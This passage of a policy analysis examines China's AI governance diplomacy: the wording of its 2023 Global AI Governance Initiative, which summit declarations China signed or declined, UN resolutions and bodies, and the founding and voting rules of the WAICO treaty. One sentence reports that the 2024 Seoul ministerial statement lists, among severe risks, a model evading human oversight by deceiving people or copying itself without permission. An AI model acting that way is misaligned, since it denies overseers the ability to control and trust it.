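The second difference is in the clause on manipulating public opinion. The Chinese text opposes using *advantages* in AI technology for this purpose, whereas the English text refers only to "AI technologies". The Chinese wording is aimed at countries that lead in AI, and it resembles the complaint about "technological strengths" in the draft declaration that guests at Wuzhen refused to sign in 2014.

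The third is the word "maliciously" (*eyi*), which the Chinese version uses twice, to qualify the obstruction of other countries' AI and the cutting of supply chains. The English version omits it both times, although the English of the 2022 position paper had included the phrase "malicious obstruction". A ban on malicious obstruction leaves a government free to restrict exports for reasons it considers legitimate, and China restricts some exports itself. The United States also says it restricts chips for legitimate security reasons, so the qualifier does not settle who is at fault.

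### "Exclusive groups" and "ideological lines"

Neither phrase appears in the 2020 data initiative, although the Clean Network was an obvious target for both. Chinese diplomats started using this language in 2021 and 2022, when the United States began to organise other governments around a shared view of the internet.

When it held its Summit for Democracy in December 2021, the United States was considering an Alliance for the Future of the Internet. Wang Wenbin, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called the alliance another "small circle" and accused Washington of "ideological discrimination" in supply chains, according to CGTN's *Internet's future cannot be controlled by a few countries* (2021). The United States postponed the alliance and, in 2022, launched a Declaration for the Future of the Internet with the European Union, Britain, Australia, Japan and other partners. Another spokesperson,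 Zhao Lijian, said both plans were "all about drawing ideological lines", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2022).

China also used the phrase outside technology policy. In the same year, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs told NATO to stop "drawing ideological lines" after the alliance set out its position on China in a new Strategic Concept. Zhao and Zhang (2022), in *G7 slammed for Cold War mentality*, report that Zhao Lijian made a similar complaint about the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. He accused its leaders of using a contrast between democracy and authoritarianism to stir up confrontation.

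In November 2022, China raised these complaints over both the internet and AI within ten days. On the 7th, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on the internet, *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2022). Global Times (2022) reported that a Chinese official contrasted it with an American approach that tried to create division "through ideology". On the 17th, China issued its position paper on AI ethics, which opposed "the building of exclusive groups" and malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development. Six weeks earlier, the United States had imposed broad controls on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The position paper does not mention these controls, but its reference to obstruction fits them better than it fits an internet declaration.

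Zhang Jun was more direct when the UN Security Council discussed AI in July 2023. He said that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Huang interprets this as a reference to the chip controls. Three months later, the Initiative described "drawing ideological lines" and "forming exclusive groups" as ways of obstructing other countries' AI.

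The sentence could have been aimed at several targets. According to International Business Times, the US Commerce Department had announced tighter chip rules, covering Nvidia's A800 and H800, the day before Xi's speech. Huang points instead to the G7's talks on AI, known as the Hiroshima process, and to the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two weeks after the speech. The new chip rules are unlikely to explain the wording, since officials would not have drafted a presidential initiative overnight and most of the vocabulary was at least a year old. The 2022 chip controls and the allied groupings are more likely targets. The controls fit most closely because the sentence is about obstructing development, and a G7 code of conduct does not stop a Chinese company from training a model.

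The English translations vary more than the Chinese wording. The Initiative uses *paitaxing jituan*, literally "exclusive groups". "Small circle" is the usual translation of *xiao quanzi*, an informal expression close to "clique". "Club" has no fixed Chinese equivalent and may stand for either. Chinese authors writing in English also mix the terms. In a China Daily article on the 2022 position paper, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against control of AI by any "rich or ideological group or club", then used the official "exclusive groups" in the next sentence. A change from "groups" to "clubs" in an English text therefore does not indicate a new policy. The translation "ideological lines" varies less. It comes from *yi yishi xingtai huaxian*, literally to draw a line by ideology.

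The two phrases are weaker evidence than the clause on suppliers that China extended cyber sovereignty to AI. They express the doctrine's demand for an equal say, but China took them from its general diplomacy against American alliances.

### Safety clauses without an internet predecessor

The Initiative's fifth proposal is its main one on safety. China calls for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and for management by tier and category, so that regulators can respond quickly. It also calls on developers to make AI easier to explain and predict, ensure that it "always remains under human control", and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.

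The internet texts contain nothing like this, but much of it had already appeared in China's position paper of November 2022. That paper called on governments to require developers to keep AI under human control and gradually make it "verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy". It also called for tiered management, early warning and evaluations of AI products before use. The main addition in 2023 was testing organised by level of risk.

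The duty on suppliers is also only partly new. In its 2020 data initiative, China had already asked states to see that their companies obeyed local law. The Chinese text is again stricter than the English, with *require* where the English has "encourage". The 2023 clause applies to whoever provides the AI and, in Chinese, adds submission to local jurisdiction. It is less clear how the clause would apply to a model that a company publishes for anyone to download. If a Kenyan firm adapts a Chinese model and sells it in Kenya, the firm is the supplier, and the original developer may have no presence there for a court to reach.

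The fifth proposal commits China to safety, but the Initiative does not say who would do the testing, reviewing or tracing. A Chinese regulator could do all of it. A foreign laboratory or an international body could too, but no clause obliges a government to admit one or to share results. China asks countries to exchange information and "share best practices", which they can do without opening a data centre or a model to anyone.

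### Western influence or sovereignty first

Huang thinks the Initiative's safety language follows Western models, "mirroring UK and US proposals for model evaluations, risk management, and trustworthiness". He hopes shared security concerns will allow the kind of cooperation that exists on climate and nuclear issues. He also notes that the official English now uses "security" where earlier statements used "safety". Both words translate the Chinese *anquan*, so this may reflect a translator's preference rather than a change of policy.

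The dates weaken part of Huang's argument. China called for human control and traceability on 17 November 2022, two weeks before the release of ChatGPT and almost a year before the British summit. Huang himself says that China arguably had the most ambitious AI regulations of the time, including an auditing system and a database of incidents. Some of the safety clauses may therefore come from China's own rules. The case for Western influence is stronger for the broad language of ethics and trustworthiness, which was used internationally by 2022, and for the risk-based testing added in 2023.

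Yaqiu Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China's AI proposals closely track its aims for the internet, where it wants state authority to come before human rights standards and the influence of non-governmental groups. As evidence, she cites the Initiative's duty to respect sovereignty, obey local law and accept local jurisdiction. She is right that this leaves little protection for users whose own government censors AI. If local law forbids chatbots from discussing a massacre, a foreign supplier that follows the Initiative must comply.

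Her argument is weaker on who takes part in AI governance. The Global AI Governance Initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, and its Chinese version uses the standard term for multi-stakeholder participation. As with the internet, though, China lets these groups take part in discussions but not in decisions.

Wang also describes a case that fits badly with the Initiative. She cites research by China Media Project on a chatbot in Uganda, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model, which repeated Beijing's views on China and softened criticism of the Ugandan government. The Initiative implies that foreign technology that shapes political opinion is a form of interference, so other governments could make the same complaint about Chinese models. Chinese officials could answer that the Initiative condemns deliberate manipulation, whereas this bias came from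 training data. Alibaba also did not build the chatbot. But the Initiative gives no way to tell manipulation from bias. ChinaTalk also found the call for open-source AI awkward, because China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

The two readings mostly concern different clauses. The safety clauses apply to developers and domestic regulators, and most Western governments could accept them. The sovereignty clauses apply between states, where Wang's reading is more accurate. A conflict would arise if one government wanted to test another's models before trusting them. The Initiative includes no procedure for such tests, and China asks in it for "full respect" for national differences. But the text does not forbid them, and governments could agree on them by consensus. "Sovereignty governs the whole" is therefore too strong a description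 of the text, although sovereignty is the default unless governments agree otherwise.

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, also regards China's AI diplomacy as a successor to its cyber diplomacy, but doubts that the developing world has adopted China's vision. He observes that many governments use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese training seminars without endorsing China's norms, and that a decade of Chinese and Russian cyber diplomacy did not win them over completely. Basu wrote in May 2026, two months before the founding of WAICO, China's new intergovernmental organisation for AI.

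### The Action Plan of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang presented the thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025. Yaqiu Wang notes two passages relevant to sovereignty. In one, China calls for a UN-centred digital governance system based on "respecting national sovereignty", and in the other it supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". According to Basu, the plan also names the UN as the "main channel" for global governance and cites the UN's Global Digital Compact.

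China thus kept the word "sovereignty" but used it for a different purpose. In 2023 it appeared in a rule for suppliers and in a warning against misuse of AI. In the passage that Wang cites from the Action Plan, it is a basis for international institutions, which is closer to how Xi used it in his 2015 speech. China also moved from supporting UN discussions about a possible institution to naming the UN as the main channel.

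China had already appealed to "national conditions" in its 2022 position paper, where it called on each government to build an ethical system for AI suited to its own conditions, stage of development and culture. The phrase is reasonable as a defence of poor countries that cannot afford European levels of regulation, but a government could also use it to reject a common safety test by arguing that the test was designed for another country.

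Other governments have signed joint texts with China that use similar language, as some had already done for the internet. Wang quotes the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, who in July 2025 called digital sovereignty and the right to development the "key" to global AI governance. In September, the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body, declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, which is nearly the wording of the 2023 initiative. In their action plan for 2025 to 2027, China and African governments oppose "ideology-based bloc confrontation", a phrase similar to the initiative's "ideological lines".

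### Xi's Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi (2026) welcomed the founding of WAICO in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, his speech opening the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026. Neither the Chinese nor the English text contains the words "sovereignty", "internal affairs", "exclusive groups" or "ideological lines".

Xi repeated several older claims in milder or more general terms. He called for "true multilateralism", an important role for the UN and a framework based on consensus. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", which is gentler than an accusation of technological monopoly. He encouraged open source, as in 2023, and warned against creating "new historical injustice" for developing countries.

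In his sharpest sentence, Xi asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". The second phrase recalls his 2015 warning against "absolute security", but this time he also complained about restrictions on technology. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) placed the speech in the context of American curbs on China's access to technology. His objection could also apply if a government demanded to inspect Chinese models while keeping its own closed.

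On culture, Xi said that AI should not "erode or undermine" the diversity of civilisations or "the uniqueness of cultures of different countries". This replaces the 2023 clause against using AI to intervene in other countries' social systems. It is wider in one respect, because a popular foreign chatbot can erode a culture without anyone intending it. A government could therefore use the principle against a foreign model that breaks no law and spreads no disinformation. The principle reflects a real concern, shared outside China, that a few companies' models will erode smaller languages and traditions. But Xi spoke of the cultures of *countries*, so the wording does not protect minority cultures within a country. Yaqiu Wang cites a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute that China uses AI models in minority languages to tighten surveillance of the people who speak them.

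Xi's speech does not include the explicit duty on suppliers, possibly because China's position in the market has changed. In 2023 American companies dominated the supply of advanced AI. By 2026 Chinese models were popular abroad, especially in developing countries, and a rule requiring suppliers to submit to local jurisdiction would heavily burden Chinese companies. The simpler explanation is that his opening address had room for only four points. He did not withdraw the earlier rule, and he praised the 2023 Initiative by name.

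The treatment of safety has changed in a similar way. Xi repeated that AI must always remain under human control and asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In the closing passage he added that measures to "forestall loss of control" needed constant refinement. He did not mention risk-level testing or traceability, the parts of the 2023 text that an outside examiner could most easily use. His new promises were about aid: 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, AI centres with six regional and international groupings, and a Chinese weather-warning system for thirty countries.

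## What China has signed and declined at AI summits and the United Nations

Summit declarations show how China applies its principles when other governments host the talks. Governments issued seven such declarations at summits outside the United Nations between February 2023 and February 2026. Four cover civilian AI and come from a series that Britain began at Bletchley Park. The other three cover military AI and come from REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series that began in the Netherlands. China endorsed four of the seven declarations. None of the seven is legally binding.

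| Text | Date | Convened by | China | What endorsers took on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | 16 February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Endorsed | Give responsible military AI a higher political priority |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Endorsed | Study the risks of the most advanced AI together; write their own risk-based policies |
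| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | Did not sign | Promote external evaluations; work on common risk thresholds and testing guidelines |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 10 September 2024 | South Korea | Did not endorse | Follow principles on law, accountability and human involvement, including human control of nuclear weapons |
| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | France and India | Signed | Widen access to AI; keep working on trust and safety; support UN talks |
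| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 5 February 2026 | Spain | Did not endorse | Test systems, keep audit trails and consider voluntary exchanges, including site visits |
| New Delhi Declaration | 19 February 2026 | India | Endorsed | Take note of voluntary schemes for sharing AI resources and skills |

Official documents name the endorsers of six of these texts. For the Blueprint, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives only a total of 61 states. The evidence that China refused to endorse it comes from press reports, including Lee's *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, and from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) includes China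 among 57 endorsers at The Hague, although Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* implies that China stayed out there too.

The lists of signatories show who signed but not why others declined. Comparing the texts can help in judging China's reasons, because China is unlikely to have declined one over a clause it accepted elsewhere.

### Bletchley and the "like-minded" countries

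In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the power of advanced AI to amplify disinformation. They promised to identify the risks together, build shared scientific evidence and develop "respective risk-based policies".

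The declaration protects each government's freedom to choose its own rules. Its endorsers accepted that approaches may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase close to the "national conditions" in China's own statements. They encouraged developers to be open about their plans for measuring dangerous capabilities, but only in a way suited to the context. A government could do all of this through its own regulators and laboratories. China therefore endorsed a serious warning about AI without giving foreigners any right to examine Chinese models.

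It also did so at a meeting whose guests Britain had chosen, two weeks after criticising "exclusive groups" in its Global AI Governance Initiative. Only 28 countries took part, so China's objection to such groups seems to depend a good deal on whether it is included.

China's participation was less clear on the second day. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the senior meeting, and that China was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Britain declined to say why. China's science ministry said the next day that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the meeting.

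### What China declined in Seoul

The next summit produced a more specific document. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union recognised their role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models that could pose severe risks. ("Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose systems.) They also planned to

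- identify, with companies and researchers, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and develop proposals before the next summit in France;
- share good practice and datasets for evaluating models, "as appropriate";
- work together on guidelines for safety testing.

The ministers gave two examples of severe risks. A model might give meaningful help to a terrorist group or other non-state actor trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

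According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, China attended in person and joined that day's discussions on safety. It is not listed among the signatories, and The Independent reported that it took part in the talks but did not sign.

The wording of the ministers' statement does not strongly support the obvious explanation, that China declined to sign it to protect its sovereignty. The ministers spoke of frameworks in their "respective jurisdictions" and of evaluating models developed there. They also requested testing methods that take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. External evaluation means evaluation by someone other than the developer, so a Chinese institute could evaluate a Chinese company's models. China had itself called for testing by level of risk seven months earlier. India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates,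 which also guard their independence, signed the statement.

The references to human rights are no better as an explanation, because China accepted similar language at Bletchley and again in Paris.

The thresholds are a more likely obstacle. If governments agree on when a model is too dangerous without safeguards, they can judge one another's companies by that standard, even without inspections. China could reasonably want to help write such a standard before accepting it. But China attended the ministers' discussion, and the Seoul statement set no thresholds and promised only further work on them.

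China's absence from the Seoul list may not reflect its cyber sovereignty doctrine. Brazil and Ireland also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but are missing from the Seoul list, and Ireland has no such doctrine.

The day before the ministers signed, 16 AI companies from China and other countries made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. According to UK government material on the summit, they also agreed to take input from governments and AI safety institutes when deciding what level of risk is unmanageable. At least one developer under Chinese jurisdiction thus promised something close to what the Chinese government declined to sign. The promise was voluntary, and the government could overrule it at any time.

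### The network of AI safety institutes

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced models. Britain and the United States announced theirs around the time of the Bletchley summit, and Japan and Singapore followed. On 21 May 2024, leaders meeting by video at the start of the Seoul summit agreed to link such bodies in an international network. The UK government (2024) lists the parties to the founding statement as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They wanted cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity".

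China was not at the session that issued this statement, so it did not refuse to join. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The leaders also built on safety-testing work from the leaders' session at Bletchley.

This sequence offers a better explanation for China's absence from the ministerial statement. On 22 May, ministers affirmed the "unique role" of AI safety institutes in international cooperation. By signing, China would have endorsed a central role for bodies that other governments had linked the day before without consulting Beijing. China's complaint about exclusive groups has substance here, since the group's members were the United States, its allies and Singapore. The explanation still has a weakness, because the statement refers each time to safety institutes "or other relevant institutions",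 which left room for a Chinese body, and India and Indonesia signed without belonging to the founding group.

The hosts also had arguments for excluding China. Testing whether a frontier model can help make weapons produces dangerous knowledge, which governments share more readily with allies. Excluding China made sharing that knowledge safer, but it also left out the country most likely to build models as capable as the American ones. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, by which time Kenya had joined.

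In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, partly to give foreign institutes a Chinese partner to talk to. It lacks the British institute's position within government. Its members can test models and meet foreign researchers, but any power to make a Chinese company hand over a model lies with state regulators.

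Such an association suits the doctrine well because it lets Chinese experts compare methods with foreign experts without having to share models or test results. It could also be a first step towards deeper cooperation, because two laboratories that agree on how to run a test can later check each other's results.

### Paris and New Delhi

China signed again in Paris, but this time the United States and Britain did not. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing told the summit that China was willing to work with others to safeguard security and share its achievements in AI, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2025).

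The French version of the text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), has sixty signatories and covers access, jobs, energy and the environment. Several passages suit China's preferences. The signatories restated the principle that countries should design their own transition strategies, wanted open AI models that respect national frameworks, and warned against market concentration. They also reaffirmed support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue under the UN.

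China signed even though other passages should have been harder for it to accept. The signatories described an approach to AI that puts human rights at its centre, and they took note of the Hiroshima process run by the G7, the kind of group Chinese diplomats complain about. China can evidently tolerate references to human rights and to other countries' groups when they commit it to nothing.

The Paris text contains much less on safety than the Seoul statement. Its signatories praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention risk thresholds, although the ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on them before the French summit. The most demanding item had therefore already been dropped when China rejoined the summit series, but nothing suggests that China removed it. France and India had chosen a wider agenda, and two of the countries that had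 signed in Seoul rejected the Paris text.

The New Delhi summit declaration went further in the same direction. Published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), it has 92 endorsers, including China, Russia, the United States and Britain. They promised to build shared understanding of AI "while respecting national sovereignty", and took note of charters, platforms and guides, almost all described as voluntary or non-binding. For security, they looked to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. The Trusted AI Commons, a collection of testing tools and benchmarks, is available for anyone to adapt to local needs.

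The word "sovereignty" in this declaration is weak evidence of Chinese influence. India, which convened the summit, has long supported non-interference, and the United States also accepted the wording. Endorsers could easily agree to respect sovereignty because the declaration commits them to nothing specific.

### The military declarations

China endorsed the first REAIM text, on military AI, even though armed forces guard their secrets whatever doctrine their government holds about the internet. The Government of the Netherlands' (2023) account of the summit describes a call to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda, and a Global Commission to clarify definitions and study how to govern the technology. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports that human rights experts criticised the text for failing to deal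 with problems such as AI-guided drones, and that China recommended working through the UN.

China sent a delegation to Seoul the following year and attended the ministers' dialogue, but declined to support the Blueprint for Action, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). Lee reported that government representatives called this text more "action-oriented" than its predecessor. GZERO Media (2024) quotes a passage that would have humans keep "control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons.

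That passage cannot fully explain China's refusal, though a nuclear power might naturally object to it. The United States, Britain and France are also nuclear powers, and they endorsed it. Two months later, Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, the drafters at A Coruña left nuclear weapons out of the text, and China still did not sign.

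Of the seven texts, the A Coruña text comes closest to providing for outside scrutiny. REAIM (2026) invites governments and others to test military AI systems thoroughly, carry out legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and keep audit trails over a system's whole life. Its proposed confidence-building measures include sharing risk assessment methods between countries, arranging ways to communicate in a crisis, and exploring "visits or exchanges related to facilities or centres of excellence".

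These commitments are weak because the measures are voluntary and governments would consider visits only "where feasible and consistent with national security". A host could keep visitors away from every weapon. The proposal does not meet the definition of an intrusive commitment, because visitors would have no right to check whether the host was keeping a promise. China had no reason to refuse it on grounds of cyber sovereignty, because a state that chooses its guests and decides what they see gives up none of its authority.

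China's decision not to sign therefore shows more caution than the doctrine requires. But the United States, which has spent years opposing China's idea of sovereignty online, also declined. The two countries lead in the technology and have the most to hide from each other, which is probably enough to explain both decisions. RSIS adds that relations between Washington and Beijing had worsened and that the process had lost momentum when the summit was delayed from 2025 to 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed at first, though the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45.

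A government can support both the summits and the UN process, as China did in 2023, so China's advice in The Hague to work through the UN is a weak explanation for its later refusals. RSIS points out that the two tracks are not rivals, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025. The endorsers in A Coruña took note of those resolutions and of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

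China signed the general texts, both civilian and military, but did not sign those that moved towards common standards or practical procedures. Seven cases are too few to prove a rule, but they show that China sometimes declines quite modest commitments, and that some of the reasons have little to do with cyber sovereignty.

### The capacity-building resolution of 2024

China has proposed its own texts at the UN. The main one is General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution, the United States supported it, and the members adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. China had backed resolution 78/265, an American text on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024.

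The Chinese resolution, which covers only non-military AI, is mostly about developing countries. It encourages richer members to help them with training, research and digital infrastructure. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment. Chinese diplomats can cite that phrase against American chip controls, but a General Assembly resolution of this kind is a recommendation and does not oblige any country to sell chips.

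Few governments would find the resolution threatening, because it lets recipients decide what help they want and donors decide what to give. It is also useful to Beijing, even if the aid is welcome and sincerely meant, because it lets China lead on AI without discussing the safety of its own models.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to create two UN bodies for AI. Resolution 79/325, which the General Assembly adopted on 26 August 2025, sets out their powers.

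The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. Their main task is to write an annual report that brings together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and other participants. The resolution scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. They share experience on matters such as safety, human rights, open-source software and the gap between rich and poor countries, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. The panel also presents its findings there.

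Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can conduct inspections or make binding decisions. If the panel wanted to know whether a Chinese or American model could help someone design a pathogen, it would have to rely on published tests and anything else the developer chose to share. It could not demand access to the model or its training records, or enter a data centre. The panel could report that evidence was missing, and governments at the Dialogue could then ask the developer's home country about it, but that country could decline to answer. Both bodies also exclude military AI, where some of the most serious disputes between China and the United States would arise.

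The two bodies may still be useful. Governments that cannot test frontier models themselves would get a shared account of the risks from experts whom no single country picked. An embarrassing finding might push a company or a regulator to act. But this influence depends on publicity, and China can support both bodies without accepting any outside check on its AI.

### Sovereignty or a voice for poorer states

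Critics think China prefers the UN because the organisation's rules protect governments from outside pressure. Members are formally equal, the Charter protects domestic jurisdiction, and texts adopted by consensus rarely contain anything a large country strongly opposes. Yaqiu Wang similarly criticises China's AI proposals for putting state authority ahead of human rights and non-governmental groups.

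Chinese officials give a different reason, which is that developing countries can take part on equal terms at the UN. The membership of the other forums gives this argument some force. None of the countries that founded the network of safety institutes was African or Latin American. The New Delhi declaration had the most endorsements of the seven summits, but only twelve of more than fifty African states endorsed it, while all of them have a vote in the General Assembly.

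The two motives are hard to separate because they usually lead to the same policy. An equal say is one of the three claims in cyber sovereignty. Many poorer governments also dislike outside interference, so a forum that gives them a voice will often protect sovereignty too. China does not have to choose between the two motives as long as UN bodies lack intrusive powers.

In 2025 the General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, with the support of most voting members. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state, including China, voted against it or abstained. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, and China acted as the other nuclear powers did, but the vote still shows that China's respect for the UN majority has limits when a resolution affects its own arsenal.

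The summits are slight evidence against both views. If China cared only about giving poorer states a voice, its decision not to endorse the text at A Coruña would be odd, since Ghana, Kenya, Senegal and Pakistan all endorsed it. China would also have had less reason to go to Bletchley, where Britain set the agenda and chose the guests, if it cared only about the protection that UN rules give it. It seems willing to use any forum in which it has a seat and the commitments are light. The UN meets both conditions more reliably than the other forums and also gives China a large audience of developing countries.

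China's motives would be easier to tell apart if it had to vote on a proposal for a UN body with power to examine frontier models in every country, especially if most developing countries supported the proposal. Resolution 79/325 grants nothing close to that power, so China's support for it reveals little about how China would vote on such a proposal.

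## The World AI Cooperation Organization

While the UN was setting up its panel and its Dialogue, China was building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Unlike the summit declarations, the treaty will bind the governments that ratify it. It is also the first AI treaty that China has initiated, so its terms show what Beijing asks of other states and of itself: money and cooperation, but apparently not access to anyone's models or data centres.

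### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, in a Shanghai speech presenting the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xi Jinping backed the proposal that November at the APEC summit in South Korea.

On 17 June 2026, a month before the signing, the State Council Information Office, which had issued the internet white papers of 2010 and 2022, held a press conference on a white paper titled *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) links the event to the preparations for WAICO, which China invited all parties to join. CGTN (2026) reported from the press conference that the new body was a step "to practice multilateralism" and a response to the Global South (loosely, the developing countries).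 China therefore introduced WAICO as part of a general programme for reforming international institutions, with AI as one example, and the safety of advanced models was not its main argument for the organization.

### Purposes and functions

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has published a commentary on the main articles. According to him, Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. It should develop AI that is centred on people and available to all, expand cooperation in an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment", narrow the gap in access to AI, and deal with AI's risks collectively. Article 3 turns these into functions:

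- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building;
- align national AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and share best practices;
- encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

The matching platform is the most practical item. If Zambia's health ministry wanted a model that could read X-rays in rural clinics, it could advertise the need and a supplier in another member country could respond. That supplier would often be Chinese, since no other member has an AI industry of similar size. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China has more than 6,200 AI enterprises.

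The promise of a non-discriminatory environment resembles the one in China's UN resolution on capacity-building. Members could cite this promise against one another, including China, but not against the United States, which has not signed.

Aligning technical standards is the WAICO function closest to AI safety. If the members agreed on one method for testing a medical chatbot, a test done in Shanghai could be accepted in Nairobi. SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, notes in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that most members have limited technical capabilities. It leaves open whether WAICO will produce "genuine pluralism or de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards". De facto adoption is a reasonable concern, because a government without its own testing laboratory can vote on a draft standard but will struggle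 to write a rival one.

Article 3 also limits WAICO to civilian AI, as the UN has done with its panel and its Dialogue. The limit clearly excludes a targeting system but is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or an army break into someone else's. Magliveras mentions no rule for deciding such cases, and a member could keep almost any project out of WAICO's discussions by calling it military.

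### Sovereignty and civilisational diversity

SESEC reports that the organisation upholds the UN Charter, "respecting national sovereignty and civilizational diversity". Other summaries are less explicit about sovereignty. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the Charter and upholds the familiar formula of "extensive consultation". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, which links the communications authorities of former Soviet states, mentions the Charter's principles in its list of objectives.

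Sovereign equality is one of the Charter's principles, so the reference to the Charter already covers most of what the doctrine requires. Naming sovereignty separately emphasizes the principle without creating a new right.

"Civilisational diversity" could make more difference in practice. In his Shanghai speech the day after the signing, Xi similarly warned against AI that erodes national cultures. In an organisation of states, governments will decide what their civilisation requires. If a working group proposed a common test of whether chatbots answer political questions truthfully, a member could object that the test reflects another civilisation's values. That objection would be far less convincing against a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, since no culture's values depend on the answer.

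### The Council and its voting rule

WAICO's two organs are the Council, where the members make decisions, and the Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups and, according to SESEC, can admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC does not mention observer seats for companies or civil society. This structure is more purely multilateral than that of the World Internet Conference.

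Under Article 7, two-thirds of the members must attend for the Council to decide anything. Members first seek consensus. If they cannot reach it "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting". The table applies this rule to three membership sizes, assuming nobody abstains.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
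|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, with any 13 members able to carry a decision in an organisation of 29, and one vote in favour enough in an organisation of three. He seems to have rounded down. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so 13 votes out of 20 fall just short, and one vote out of two is only half.

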